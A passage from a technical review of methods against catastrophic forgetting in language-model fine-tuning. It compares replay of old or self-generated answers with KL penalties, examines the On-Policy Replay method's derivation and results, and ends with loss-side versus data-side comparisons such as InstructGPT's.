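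Cross-entropy on gold answers pulls the model towards a different target, the dataset's distribution. In the earlier example, the model gives two answers equal probability, but the first is right 80 per cent of the time. Replaying gold answers then pushes the first answer's logit up with an average strength of 0.3, even before the model has drifted. This may well improve performance on the old task, which a pure anchor cannot do. But a chat model's gold answers usually come from another writer, so replaying them also changes the style of its replies.

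Answers from a different model have the same drawback. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, mixing in chat replies from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its chat skills better than mixing in replies from the larger Qwen3-32B.

### Noise from sampled answers

The average gradients are equal, but the gradients in any one batch can be very different. The KL penalty pulls each token's probability towards the old model's probability for it, while cross-entropy on a sampled token pulls that token's probability towards 1 and all others towards 0 (*ForkLeft*, 2026).

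Suppose the old model chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each. At the old weights, the KL gradient is zero. Training on a sampled token instead pushes the first token's logit up or down by 0.5, depending on which token was sampled. These pushes cancel on average, but the mean of n samples still has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 samples.

If the model's probability has drifted from 0.5 to 0.55, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats and the gradient pulling it back towards the old model is 0.05, which is no larger than the noise from 100 samples. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the gradient would take 10,000 samples.

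The noise depends on how uncertain the old model was. For a token with probability 0.99, an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by only 0.01. Replay is therefore fairly precise for one-letter answers that the model had mastered, but much noisier for free-form replies, which have many acceptable wordings.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, 2026) prove a general version of this for a class of simple models that includes logistic regression. Training on sampled labels and training on an ideal teacher's full predictions lead to the same solution, but sampled labels add gradient noise that grows with the variance of the labels. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on web text, using either the actual next tokens or the predictions of a medium-sized GPT-2. Training on the full predictions reached a given loss in fewer steps, and the reduction was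 largest on the least predictable text. The experiment is only indirect evidence about replay, because the next tokens came from real text and not from the teacher.

Thinking Machines isolated the effect of noise by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own replies, sampled at temperature 1. The average gradient is zero at the start, so training without noise would leave the model unchanged, but instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the decline eventually stopped, but the score did not recover.

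Their explanation is that every finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, and training on this sampling noise moves the weights. Samples from a fixed model should pull the weights back, but this pull outweighs the noise only once the drift is large enough. AdamW may add to the problem because it rescales gradients by their usual size, so it can take sizeable steps even when the gradient is pure noise.

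The same problem limits replay in mixed training. Thinking Machines mixed company documents with Qwen3-8B's own chat replies in many proportions, but no mix preserved the original instruction-following score, and neither did training on the chat replies alone.

Reusing stored answers makes the noise harder to remove, because the errors no longer vary from step to step and the model may memorise the texts, as it could in Self-SFT. A KL penalty avoids this because it uses a stored answer only for the positions where it compares the two models. The target at each position is still the old model's full distribution.

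Full distributions alone do not always give the best results. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) trained small student models to imitate larger teachers and found that adding sampled tokens to the full-distribution loss improved the results. The students matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text but made fewer damaging departures when generating text themselves. The paper suggests that sampled targets concentrate probability on a few tokens, which helps where a single wrong token ruins the answer, such as a plus sign in a calculation. This probably matters less for replay, because the trained model starts out identical to its teacher and only has to stay close.

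### From web text to mathematics and Verilog

Marek and colleagues compared the two losses. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, stopping when the loss on held-out mathematics began to rise. The replay data was either the original web text or text that the model had generated before fine-tuning. Both losses used a coefficient of 10.

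Plain fine-tuning learned the mathematics but raised the loss on web text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting and worked equally well with generated and real text. Cross-entropy on replay data was only slightly worse. LoRA learned less and forgot more than plain fine-tuning.

Marek and colleagues attribute the gap between the losses to gradient noise and small batches. By default, their replay batches were a quarter the size of the new-task batches, and a coefficient of 10 also multiplies the noise that replay adds to the total gradient by ten. Cross-entropy still came close, which suggests that the noise is often tolerable at a low learning rate (0.00001 in these runs).

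They then tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model that people use in practice, by training it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so they replayed either text generated by the model or substitute text from the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and general knowledge.

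The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both kinds of text. Cross-entropy on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning with no replay at all. The gradients at the old weights explain why the choice of text matters so much more for one loss than for the other:

| Replay text | Loss | Gradient at the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the old model | Cross-entropy | Zero on average, but noisy |
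| Samples from the old model | KL penalty | Exactly zero |
| Text from another source | Cross-entropy | Usually not zero |
| Text from another source | KL penalty | Exactly zero |

A KL penalty uses the text only as context for comparing the two models, whereas cross-entropy trains the model to predict the text itself. Under cross-entropy, the OLMo data therefore became a second new task for Llama. The original web text did little harm in the 205-million-parameter experiment, presumably because the model had just been pretrained entirely on that distribution.

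Multiple-choice tests like these can miss the damage to chat replies that Shi and colleagues measured, so the Verilog result is good evidence only about general knowledge.

### Generating text without old prompts

A model needs prompts to replay its own answers, but chat models usually can't invent realistic user requests because their training masks out the user's side of the conversation. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Llama only the beginning-of-text token and sampling at temperature 1. Although Llama had been trained as a chat model, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and Python code.

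The small models needed an extra cue to determine which collection of texts they imitated. Each training text had begun with a special token for its collection, so Marek and colleagues started the generated texts with the same token. They also trained a model with two million parameters on four simple digit tasks, such as adding and sorting, one after another. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier tasks stayed intact with this replay but collapsed without it.

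Free generation may not be the most efficient way to produce text for replay. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. Generated text made up half of the data in the second stage. When generation began from a special token, as in an older method called LAMOL, the model later got the first token of an old fact right 21 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 56 per cent when generation began from the snippets of the new biographies that received the most attention from the model, and 19 per cent when the snippets were chosen at random. The selected snippets are probably better at prompting the model to produce old facts that share words with the new ones, and training on new text seems most likely to overwrite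 those facts.

Another option is to name the skills worth preserving. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) prompted a frozen copy of the model with descriptions and examples of old tasks and had it write new questions and answers for those tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B on C-STANCE, the Chinese stance task, and tested it on four other tasks that the replay data did not cover.

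| Replay data | Gain or loss on the four uncovered tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −4.34 |
| One old task | −3.99 |
| Four old tasks, real questions and answers | +0.86 |
| Four old tasks, generated questions and answers | +1.07 |

C-STANCE accuracy rose by almost 28 points in every case. Replaying a single task hardly protected the others, so variety in the replayed tasks was important. Gold answers did about as well as the model's own, as expected for tasks with short answers, which have little style for training on the dataset to change.

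Replay can also take the place of new-task data. In another experiment, Cho and colleagues used 59 of a fixed total of 256 examples for replay. The largest loss on an uncovered task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on the new task, a set of medical questions, fell from 1.17 to 0.49 points. The experiment used only two random seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Developers of large models already use this kind of replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers published its post-training data. Jupiter-N's developers mixed their new data with Nemotron's own answers to general chat prompts and with some of its original training data.

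### When the model has no room left

Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the network lacks the capacity to hold both the old knowledge and the new. *How much can language models memorize?* measures the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with six million parameters can store about 2.7 megabytes.

Such a limit probably explains why the six-million-parameter network in Marek's experiments could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English. Changing the KL coefficient only traded performance in one language for performance in the other. The network had trained on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using compute efficiently, learned Spanish with almost no loss of English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and longest-trained models never reached the target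 loss on Spanish, even after 100 passes over the data.

This could matter because developers train some small released models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog with little measured forgetting, and in the smaller models replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so they don't show when a larger model would run out of capacity over a long sequence of tasks.

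Replay can also save training time where there is room for it. A low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs proportionally more steps to learn the same amount. In the English and Spanish experiments, mixing replay into each batch prevented most of the forgetting that a high learning rate would otherwise cause.

### Old and new behaviour as two bell curves

Marek's experiments suggest that the training loss has to include some old data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove this for a very simple model, which they take from the bell-curve simulations of Chen, Razin and colleagues. One bell curve, p_o, represents the old behaviour and another, p_n, the new behaviour. The model's outputs follow a mixture of the two:

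q_β = β · p_o + (1 − β) · p_n

In the basic version, both curves are already exactly right and have the same shape and width. Training changes only β, the weight on the old behaviour.

SFT on new data alone minimises KL(p_n || q_β). If the curves don't overlap, this equals log(1/(1 − β)), which is 0.69 nats at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. The loss therefore keeps falling until the old behaviour has disappeared, even though the model had represented it perfectly. β = 0 is provably the only minimum for any two different distributions, not just for bell curves.

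However, the old behaviour fades more and more slowly. Under continuous gradient descent with no overlap, β takes about ten times as long to fall from 0.5 to 0.01 as to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A short training run can therefore stop well before the theoretical endpoint.

If a fraction r of the training data comes from the old curve, the loss is lowest at exactly β = r. By the identity, a KL penalty on old samples with coefficient λ puts the minimum at β = λ/(1 + λ), so a coefficient of 0.25 keeps a weight of 0.2 on the old curve. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also consider adding a fixed share of the old curve to the model's outputs while training only on new data. Training still drives β to zero, so the only old behaviour left is the share added by hand.

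The theory doesn't account for prompts, so taken literally it would mean that 5 per cent replay preserves only 5 per cent of the old behaviour. If the prompts make the task clear, a sufficiently flexible language model does best by keeping its old answers to old prompts while learning new answers to new ones, whatever the share of replay. The result applies more directly to prompts that the tasks share, where old and new answers compete.

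Wang, Shang and colleagues reached a related conclusion for facts in a one-layer transformer. Replay changed where training converged, while penalties on important weights, such as EWC, only slowed forgetting. Their argument assumes that many of the relevant weights have almost no measured importance, since a strong penalty on every weight would also change where training converges. It also doesn't cover a KL penalty on outputs, which changes the convergence point in the same way as replay.

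Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan contrast SFT with reinforcement learning, which they represent as minimising the reverse KL from a target mixture,

KL(q_β || α · p_o + (1 − α) · p_n)

This has its minimum at β = α, so the model keeps its old behaviour. If the old curve is already in the right place, training pushes it very little. The push shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.011 at δ = 6.

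Much of this contrast comes from the choice of target. The reinforcement learning target contains the old behaviour with weight α, while the SFT target contains none of it. Forward KL from the same mixture would also be lowest at β = α, and reverse KL from the new curve alone would be lowest at β = 0. The theorems therefore don't show that reversing the KL divergence prevents forgetting when the target contains none of the old behaviour.

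When the target already includes the old behaviour, replay leaves the best value of β unchanged but makes training more reliable. Reinforcement learning uses samples from the current model, and if β has fallen to 0.01, a batch of 64 samples has a 53 per cent chance of containing no old behaviour. The update then resembles training on new data alone. Drawing 10 per cent of each batch from the old curve reduces that chance to 0.06 per cent. To keep the average gradient the same, the trainer multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the mixed batch. This ratio is never more than 1.11, so the correction adds little noise.

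The same analysis applies to the 2026 version of SDFT. Under the theory's assumptions, the student ends up with the same weight on old behaviour as the teacher has when conditioned on the demonstration. If the demonstration removes the old behaviour from the teacher, the student loses it too.

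## Replaying filtered answers: On-Policy Replay

Replaying everything the old model generates also replays its mistakes, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues filter the answers in On-Policy Replay (OPR). After each task, the latest checkpoint answers old prompts, a scorer ranks the answers, and only the best ones join the next task's data. Training is still ordinary SFT, without a teacher or a KL term.

On TRACE, OPR caused less forgetting than replaying gold answers at every buffer size tested. The paper argues that this is because highly scored answers keep drift small, but its derivation doesn't establish that. Its experiments also don't show whether the model's own wording matters at all.

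### The algorithm

Between one task and the next, OPR works as follows:

1. The trainer collects the 5,000 training prompts of every earlier task, without their gold answers.
2. The current checkpoint generates one answer per prompt, with at most 512 tokens and a temperature of 0.1.
3. A scorer rates each answer.
4. The trainer keeps the b highest-scoring answers, divided evenly among the earlier tasks, as the replay buffer.
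5. The checkpoint trains on the next task's data and the buffer together, with cross-entropy.

The budget b is a fraction ρ of the new task's 5,000 examples. With ρ = 1%, the buffer holds 50 answers in total, or about seven per earlier task in the last stage. The checkpoint answers all the old prompts again after every stage, so a full TRACE run generates up to 140,000 answers and keeps 350 of them, 50 in each of seven buffers.

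The default version, OPR-RU, scores an answer with the task's own evaluation metric. This is exact match for C-STANCE, FOMC, ScienceQA and the two arithmetic tasks, and text similarity for the rest. The other version, OPR-SC, uses the model's confidence in its answer, measured as the average log-probability per token:

score(x, y) = (1/n) · Σₜ log π_old(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The software computes these probabilities during generation anyway, so OPR-SC needs no gold answers and almost no extra work.

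OPR requires the trainer to keep every old prompt, and OPR-RU also requires the gold answers for scoring. A trainer who has kept both could replay far more than 50 gold answers, so the small buffer saves training time but not storage.

### A bound that an empty buffer would satisfy

Chen, Zhu and colleagues start from the proportional bound, which limits forgetting by the drift of each update on old prompts. That bound does not hold in general, but keeping drift small would still be worthwhile under the square-root bound. They model the buffer as samples from the distribution

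q(y | x) = π_old(y | x) / Z(x) for answers that score at least τ, and 0 for the rest

where Z(x) is the probability that an answer passes. The argument then has four steps:

1. A high confidence score means a low loss. Under the old model, a kept answer of n tokens has a cross-entropy of at most ℓ_max = −n · τ. For OPR-RU, they assume that correct answers also tend to be likely ones.
2. A low loss means a small gradient. If the loss is never negative and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the average replay gradient g satisfies ‖g‖² ≤ 2L · ℓ_max.
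3. This gradient equals the gradient of KL(q || π_θ), so following it downhill moves the model towards q.
4. A small gradient means little drift. A step of size η against g causes a reverse KL of about ½η² · gᵀFg, which is at most L · σ_max · η² · ℓ_max. Here σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F.

The result applies to an update that consists only of the replay gradient. With an empty buffer, g is zero and the bound is zero too, although forgetting would then be at its worst. A real update also contains the gradient from the new task, g_new, and its drift is about

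½η² · (g_new + ρg)ᵀ F (g_new + ρg)

when old and new answers have similar lengths. The new task's gradient is what makes the model forget, and the derivation places no limit on it. So the derivation shows that replaying confident answers does little damage by itself, which is different from showing that it protects anything.

### The pull back towards old answers

Replay protects old answers because its gradient grows as the model forgets them. Suppose the old model gave a probability of 0.99 to a one-letter answer to an old prompt. The size of the gradient on that letter's logit is one minus the letter's probability, so it is only 0.01 at first. If training on the new task lowers the probability to 0.5, the gradient grows to 0.5.

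More generally, for a small change Δ in the weights, the quadratic approximation gives an average replay gradient of FΔ on unfiltered samples, which grows in proportion to the distance from the old weights. The paper's bound describes the first step after a stage begins, when the pull toward the old weights is weakest.

The size of the buffer limits how strong the pull can get. With answers of equal length, ρ acts as the penalty coefficient λ. If the new task pushes the old letter's logit down with a constant strength of 0.005, the two forces balance where ρ · (1 − p) = 0.005, so a 10 per cent buffer holds the letter's probability p at 0.95 and a 1 per cent buffer holds it at 0.5. Against a push of 0.02, the larger buffer would hold p at 0.8, but with the smaller one p would fall towards 0 because the pull can never exceed 0.01.

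A 1 per cent buffer did much better than this on TRACE. Plain SFT on ScienceQA reduced FOMC accuracy to zero. With OPR-RU, accuracy after the same stage was 63 per cent, although the buffer contained only 12 or 13 FOMC answers. Assuming a constant push is probably too pessimistic in such cases. FOMC prompts specify the style of answer, so once a few examples have trained the network to treat them differently from ScienceQA prompts, training on ScienceQA no longer has to push the network away from its FOMC answers.

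### How the filter changes the target

With filtering, the replay loss trains the model towards q instead of the old model. If 60 per cent of the answers to a prompt pass the filter, q lies log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats from the old model, as calculated for filtered answers to new prompts. Because q differs from the old model, the average replay gradient is no longer zero at the old weights. If the prompt has a single right answer, with probability 0.6, training initially pushes that answer's logit up with a strength of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

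*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the general form, in which cross-entropy on positively rewarded samples trains the model towards the reward-weighted sampling distribution. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that such training maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective. OPR's filtered replay is therefore partly further training on the old tasks, and does not simply hold the model near its previous checkpoint. This may well be an advantage, since it can improve old answers, which exact anchoring rules out.

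The low temperature also moves the target. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that gives two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 produces them 98.3 and 1.7 per cent of the time. Even before filtering, this distribution has a KL divergence of 0.43 nats from the old model. But the answers vary little between samples, which removes most of the sampling noise of ordinary replay.

OPR also ranks answers across prompts, so the filter changes which prompts the model trains on. Suppose the model passes 90 per cent of the time on one half of a task's prompts and 30 per cent on the other half. The overall pass rate is 60 per cent, but 75 per cent of the passing answers come from the easier half. Of the 0.51 nats, 0.13 comes from this shift towards easier prompts and 0.38 from the change in the answers themselves.

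Filters of this kind have badly skewed other datasets. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, had a vision-language model answer mathematics problems spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, and kept the correct answers. The easiest level supplied 51.1 per cent of them, and the hardest was almost absent. Over repeated rounds of training and sampling, problems the model always solved took up a growing share, and the answers to the hardest problems shrank by more than half. *DART-Math* (2024) reports that an earlier mathematics dataset, built with similar filtering, had lost over half of the hardest problems.

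These datasets kept several answers to each easy problem, whereas OPR generates only one per prompt. But OPR can be far more selective, since a 1 per cent budget keeps about seven of 5,000 answers in the last stage. This selectivity matters less for OPR-RU, which scores answers by exact match, because thousands of correct answers tie for first place. Confidence scores rarely tie, so OPR-SC keeps the prompts on which the model is most certain.

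Those prompts may do little to prevent forgetting. Suppose the old model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999 on one prompt and 0.7 on another, and training on a new task lowers both logits by 2. The first probability falls to 0.9993 and the second to 0.24. Replaying the first prompt would then produce a push of 0.0007, compared with 0.76 for the second. A buffer of very easy prompts would therefore produce almost no push while the model forgot the harder ones.

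The trainer rebuilds the buffer after each stage, so OPR-RU also drops any prompt the model has begun to get wrong, as long as enough correct answers remain. Gold replay could still correct the model on that prompt.

### Results at four buffer sizes

Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared OPR-RU with gold replay on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They report a BWT of −13.93 and a final accuracy of 55.02 without replay.

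| Budget ρ | BWT, gold answers | BWT, OPR-RU | Final accuracy, gold answers | Final accuracy, OPR-RU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.27 | −2.29 | 62.57 | 65.45 |
| 2% | −3.89 | −1.71 | 63.68 | 65.59 |
| 5% | −3.53 | −1.43 | 64.50 | 65.78 |
| 10% | −1.37 | −0.65 | 66.08 | 65.92 |

OPR-RU roughly halved the remaining forgetting at every budget, but gold replay had slightly higher final accuracy at the 10 per cent budget. Together, these results imply that the OPR model scored about 0.8 points lower immediately after each task, so it had slightly less accuracy to lose.

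The comparison at 1 per cent may understate how well OPR performs, because the paper describes gold replay as using 1 per cent of each earlier task. Gold replay would then use 350 examples in the last stage, while OPR uses 50.

However, as with plain SFT, the paper's averages do not match its scores for individual tasks. At 1 per cent, the eight final scores average 65.5 for gold replay and 66.1 for OPR-RU, so OPR's lead is 0.6 points rather than the reported 2.9. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the lead calculated this way is 0.9 points rather than 3.6. The scores after each stage on Qwen2.5 give a BWT of −3.73 for gold replay and −2.97 for OPR-RU, so OPR-RU reduces forgetting by 20 per cent rather than the reported 46.

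The results on the third model, Qwen3-8B, add little evidence. All eight of its OPR-SC scores are exactly 2.58 points above those of Qwen2.5, and most of its gold-replay scores are exactly 0.40 points above. Separately trained models are very unlikely to differ by the same amount on eight unrelated tasks, so the table probably contains an error.

The next table uses the stage-by-stage results for Qwen2.5 to show how much each task's score changed between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence.

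| Old task | No replay | Gold answers, 1% | OPR-RU, 1% | OPR-SC, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | −9.7 | −2.3 | −1.1 | −4.6 |
| FOMC | −45.3 | −3.6 | −2.1 | −3.8 |
| MeetingBank | −9.1 | −9.3 | −5.6 | −5.8 |
| Py150 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| ScienceQA | −9.4 | −1.6 | −8.0 | −2.2 |
| NumGLUE-cm | −1.3 | −6.6 | −1.6 | +2.5 |
| NumGLUE-ds | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | −11.3 | −3.7 | −3.0 | −2.1 |

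Gold replay alone reduced forgetting about 90% as much as OPR-RU did, so most of the benefit came simply from training on old prompts.

It is also doubtful that OPR-RU's remaining advantage comes from the model's own wording. On C-STANCE, FOMC and the two arithmetic tasks, the gold answer is a bare letter or number, so any answer that matches it exactly is the same text. On these tasks, OPR-RU therefore differs from gold replay only in the choice of prompts. Yet these are the tasks on which it gained most, with an average loss of 1.3 points compared with 3.2 for gold replay. On the three tasks where the texts can differ, OPR-RU lost more on average (5.2 points compared with 4.4). That average includes a clear gain on MeetingBank and a large loss on ScienceQA. OPR-SC also replayed the model's own explanations but did not have the same loss on ScienceQA. The results cover too few tasks and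 are too uneven to establish whether the model's own wording helps.

Even the longer answers may resemble the gold ones. OPR reuses prompts that the model trained on for three to seven passes, so the model may have partly memorised the gold text.

### Replaying the worst answers

To test the theory, Chen, Zhu and colleagues filled the 10 per cent buffer with the lowest-scoring answers from the same pool. Their derivation predicts that these answers protect the model less, because unlikely answers have large losses and gradients.

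| Answers in the buffer (10%) | BWT | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | −0.65 | 65.92 |
| Gold | −1.37 | 66.08 |
| Lowest-scoring | −3.47 | 65.01 |

The prediction was correct, but the test doesn't separate the effect of unlikely answers from the effect of wrong ones. The scorer was the task metric, so on the exact-match tasks the lowest-scoring answers are wrong, unless the model gets nearly all of its training prompts right. A buffer of wrong answers should reduce accuracy however likely the model was to produce them.

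On the tasks with one-letter answers, low likelihood is a poor explanation for the harm from replaying the model's errors. At a temperature of 0.1, the model almost always gives its most probable answer, even when that answer is wrong. With three labels, the most probable one has a probability of at least a third and a loss of at most 1.1 nats. The gold label is less probable than the wrong label the model chose, so if unlikely targets were the problem, gold answers to these prompts would do more harm than the model's errors. The experiment cannot confirm this directly, because gold replay did not use the same hard prompts.

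The paper draws two conflicting conclusions from this test. The abstract states that "the active ingredient in OPR is the on-policy distribution", while the section on the experiment states that "the high-reward filter is the decisive factor". The data come closer to supporting the second conclusion, since both OPR buffers contained the model's own answers and only the scores differed. But a filter that only removes wrong answers gives OPR no advantage over gold answers, which are already right.

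Replaying even the worst answers prevented about three quarters of the forgetting that the paper reports without replay. A wrong FOMC label is still a single letter, so replaying it can preserve the answer format, and much of the forgetting on FOMC is a change of format. The test therefore doesn't rule out that replaying almost anything from the old tasks helps a great deal.

An unfiltered buffer of the model's own answers would have been a more informative comparison, as would gold answers to exactly the prompts that OPR selects. Other papers offer some evidence on both parts of the question. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, samples from the old model were enough to prevent forgetting on four digit tasks, which that model rarely got wrong. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reports that, for vision-language models trained with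 reinforcement learning, answers with identical rewards can differ widely in KL divergence from the previous model, and that this divergence correlates strongly with forgetting. So likelihood under the previous model may matter even among correct answers, though OPR's own test can't show this.

### Confident mistakes

Scoring by confidence can select wrong answers for replay. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer to one prompt with probability 0.95 and a right answer to another with probability 0.7. OPR-SC ranks the wrong answer first, and replaying it raises its probability further. This makes later training less likely to correct the mistake, but it hardly affects BWT because the model already got that prompt wrong.

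Chen, Zhu and colleagues use this to explain OPR-SC's poor result on NumGLUE-cm, where it ended at 59.6 compared with 67.7 for OPR-RU. The timing rules out much of that explanation, because OPR-SC had already scored only 57.1 at the end of the NumGLUE-cm stage, before any answers to that task entered the buffer, and its score then rose. The model must have learned the task poorly in the first place. Answers replayed from other tasks may have interfered, or the low score may be due to chance.

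Selecting answers by confidence could cause a different problem on tasks with few labels. If the model is most confident about one label, the seven most confident answers may all have that label, and replaying them would teach the model to favour it. This might explain why OPR-SC lost more than OPR-RU on C-STANCE and FOMC, though Chen, Zhu and colleagues do not report the labels in the buffer.

### Which old prompts to replay

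Other methods keep gold answers and focus on which examples to store. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) stores the most surprising examples, meaning those with the highest average loss per token, which is nearly the opposite of OPR-SC's rule. *SuRe* argues that high-loss examples have large gradients, so a few of them can stand in for much of the old task's influence on the weights. In OPR's derivation, a small gradient at the old weights is the goal, whereas *SuRe* takes it as a sign that an example contributes little.

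They tested the idea by training T5, an older language model, on 15 classification and question-answering tasks in sequence. The fair comparison is with a random buffer that also holds the same number of examples per task:

| Examples in the buffer | Final accuracy, random | Final accuracy, most surprising |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| 300 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| 500 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| 1,500 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

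The gains are small, and there are none at the smallest size. The rule works only when the trainer computes surprise over the whole text, including the prompt. Computing surprise on the labels alone gave 61.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.1 per cent for whole texts under the same procedure. Hazard and colleagues think that the buffer then filled with the few labels the model found most surprising. Ranking by the most confident label could instead fill it with the few labels the model found least surprising.

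Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GeRe*, avoid choosing old prompts by replaying the same 1,000 passages of general web text throughout. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 15 tasks. Ordinary cross-entropy on the passages raised the final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.3 to 50.5, but raised the average over the 15 tasks only from 37.5 to 39.3. Adding a KL term brought that average to 42.0, while keeping the network's last hidden layer close to its original state on the same passages brought it to 74.5. The gap between these two methods may be exaggerated, because Zhang and colleagues tried much larger weights for the hidden-layer losses than for the KL term. With plain cross-entropy, the thousand general passages helped these 15 tasks much less than a dozen prompts from FOMC itself helped FOMC in TRACE.

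The strongest evidence against keeping only easy prompts comes from reinforcement learning. In *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) store up to 80 prompts per task and have the current model generate new answers to them, with a reward for correct answers and a small KL penalty on these prompts only. They keep a prompt only if the model, at the end of the task, answers it correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. Among those, they prefer prompts where training most increased the probability of correct answers and reduced that of wrong ones.

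On-Policy Replay tests its method on the MRCL image-reasoning tasks, after correcting leaked answers and scoring errors in the benchmark. With these corrections, CPO's final average on the 4B model was 61.6, down from 67.3 in the original paper. With replay, the 4B model reached 69.4. Choosing at random among the prompts with mixed results lowered this to 66.6, dropping the requirement for mixed results lowered it to 60.8, and removing the KL penalty lowered it to 67.0.

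The training method partly explains this result. If all eight attempts at a prompt receive the same reward, none is better than the average and the reward provides no gradient, so an easy prompt is useless until the model starts to fail on it. In SFT, an easy prompt still gives a small gradient, which grows as the model forgets. Even so, the result is some evidence against OPR's ranking, which fills the buffer with prompts that the model already answers well.

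In fine-tuning more generally, *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared five ways of choosing examples by difficulty and also found random selection consistently competitive and often the best. A trainer using OPR could therefore draw old prompts at random, sample several answers to each, and keep one that passes. If none passes, the trainer could use the gold answer, which would keep hard prompts in the buffer. Comparing this buffer with one containing only gold answers to the same prompts would isolate the effect of the model's own wording.

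## Direct comparisons of loss-side and data-side methods

Few experiments compare a loss-side method with a data-side method on the same tasks. Those experiments usually also change something else, most often the prompts, so a difference in forgetting may have little to do with whether the constraint is in the loss or in the data.

### Pretraining text or a stronger KL penalty

An early comparison comes from the development of InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. The second stage made the model worse at several older language tasks. The full training objective, which the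 model maximises, contains two possible remedies:

reward − β · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + γ · log π_θ(pretraining text)

The β term, averaged over the model's own answers, is a reverse KL penalty for moving away from the model trained on the demonstrations. The γ term is ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's pretraining data. The table gives few-shot scores for the largest model.

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning, KL term only | With pretraining text too |
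|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tests whether a stronger KL penalty can replace pretraining text in the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Without that text, the KL coefficient β was raised as far as 2.0, 100 times its default, with the penalty measured against the original pretrained model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With pretraining text, setting its loss weight γ to 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward, and a value of 27.8 worked well at every model size.

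The KL penalty acted only on the new instruction prompts, while the γ term acted on old text, so this result is weaker evidence for the data side than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining distribution is what matters. A KL penalty computed on pretraining text would have been a fairer comparison. *Forgetting in Language Models* compared the two losses on identical text and found slightly less forgetting with the KL penalty.

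The KL term was still needed to limit over-optimisation of the reward. Even with pretraining text in the mix, people rated the answers poorly when the KL coefficient β was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time.

The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar combination but reports better results for the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.04, the KL term was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, though the report does not extend this claim to code and mathematics. The reading comprehension result conflicts with the earlier finding on SQuADv2 and DROP, which are both reading tests. The Qwen developers attribute their result to their specific reward model, and it may not carry over to other reward models.

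### KL penalties on new answers in supervised fine-tuning

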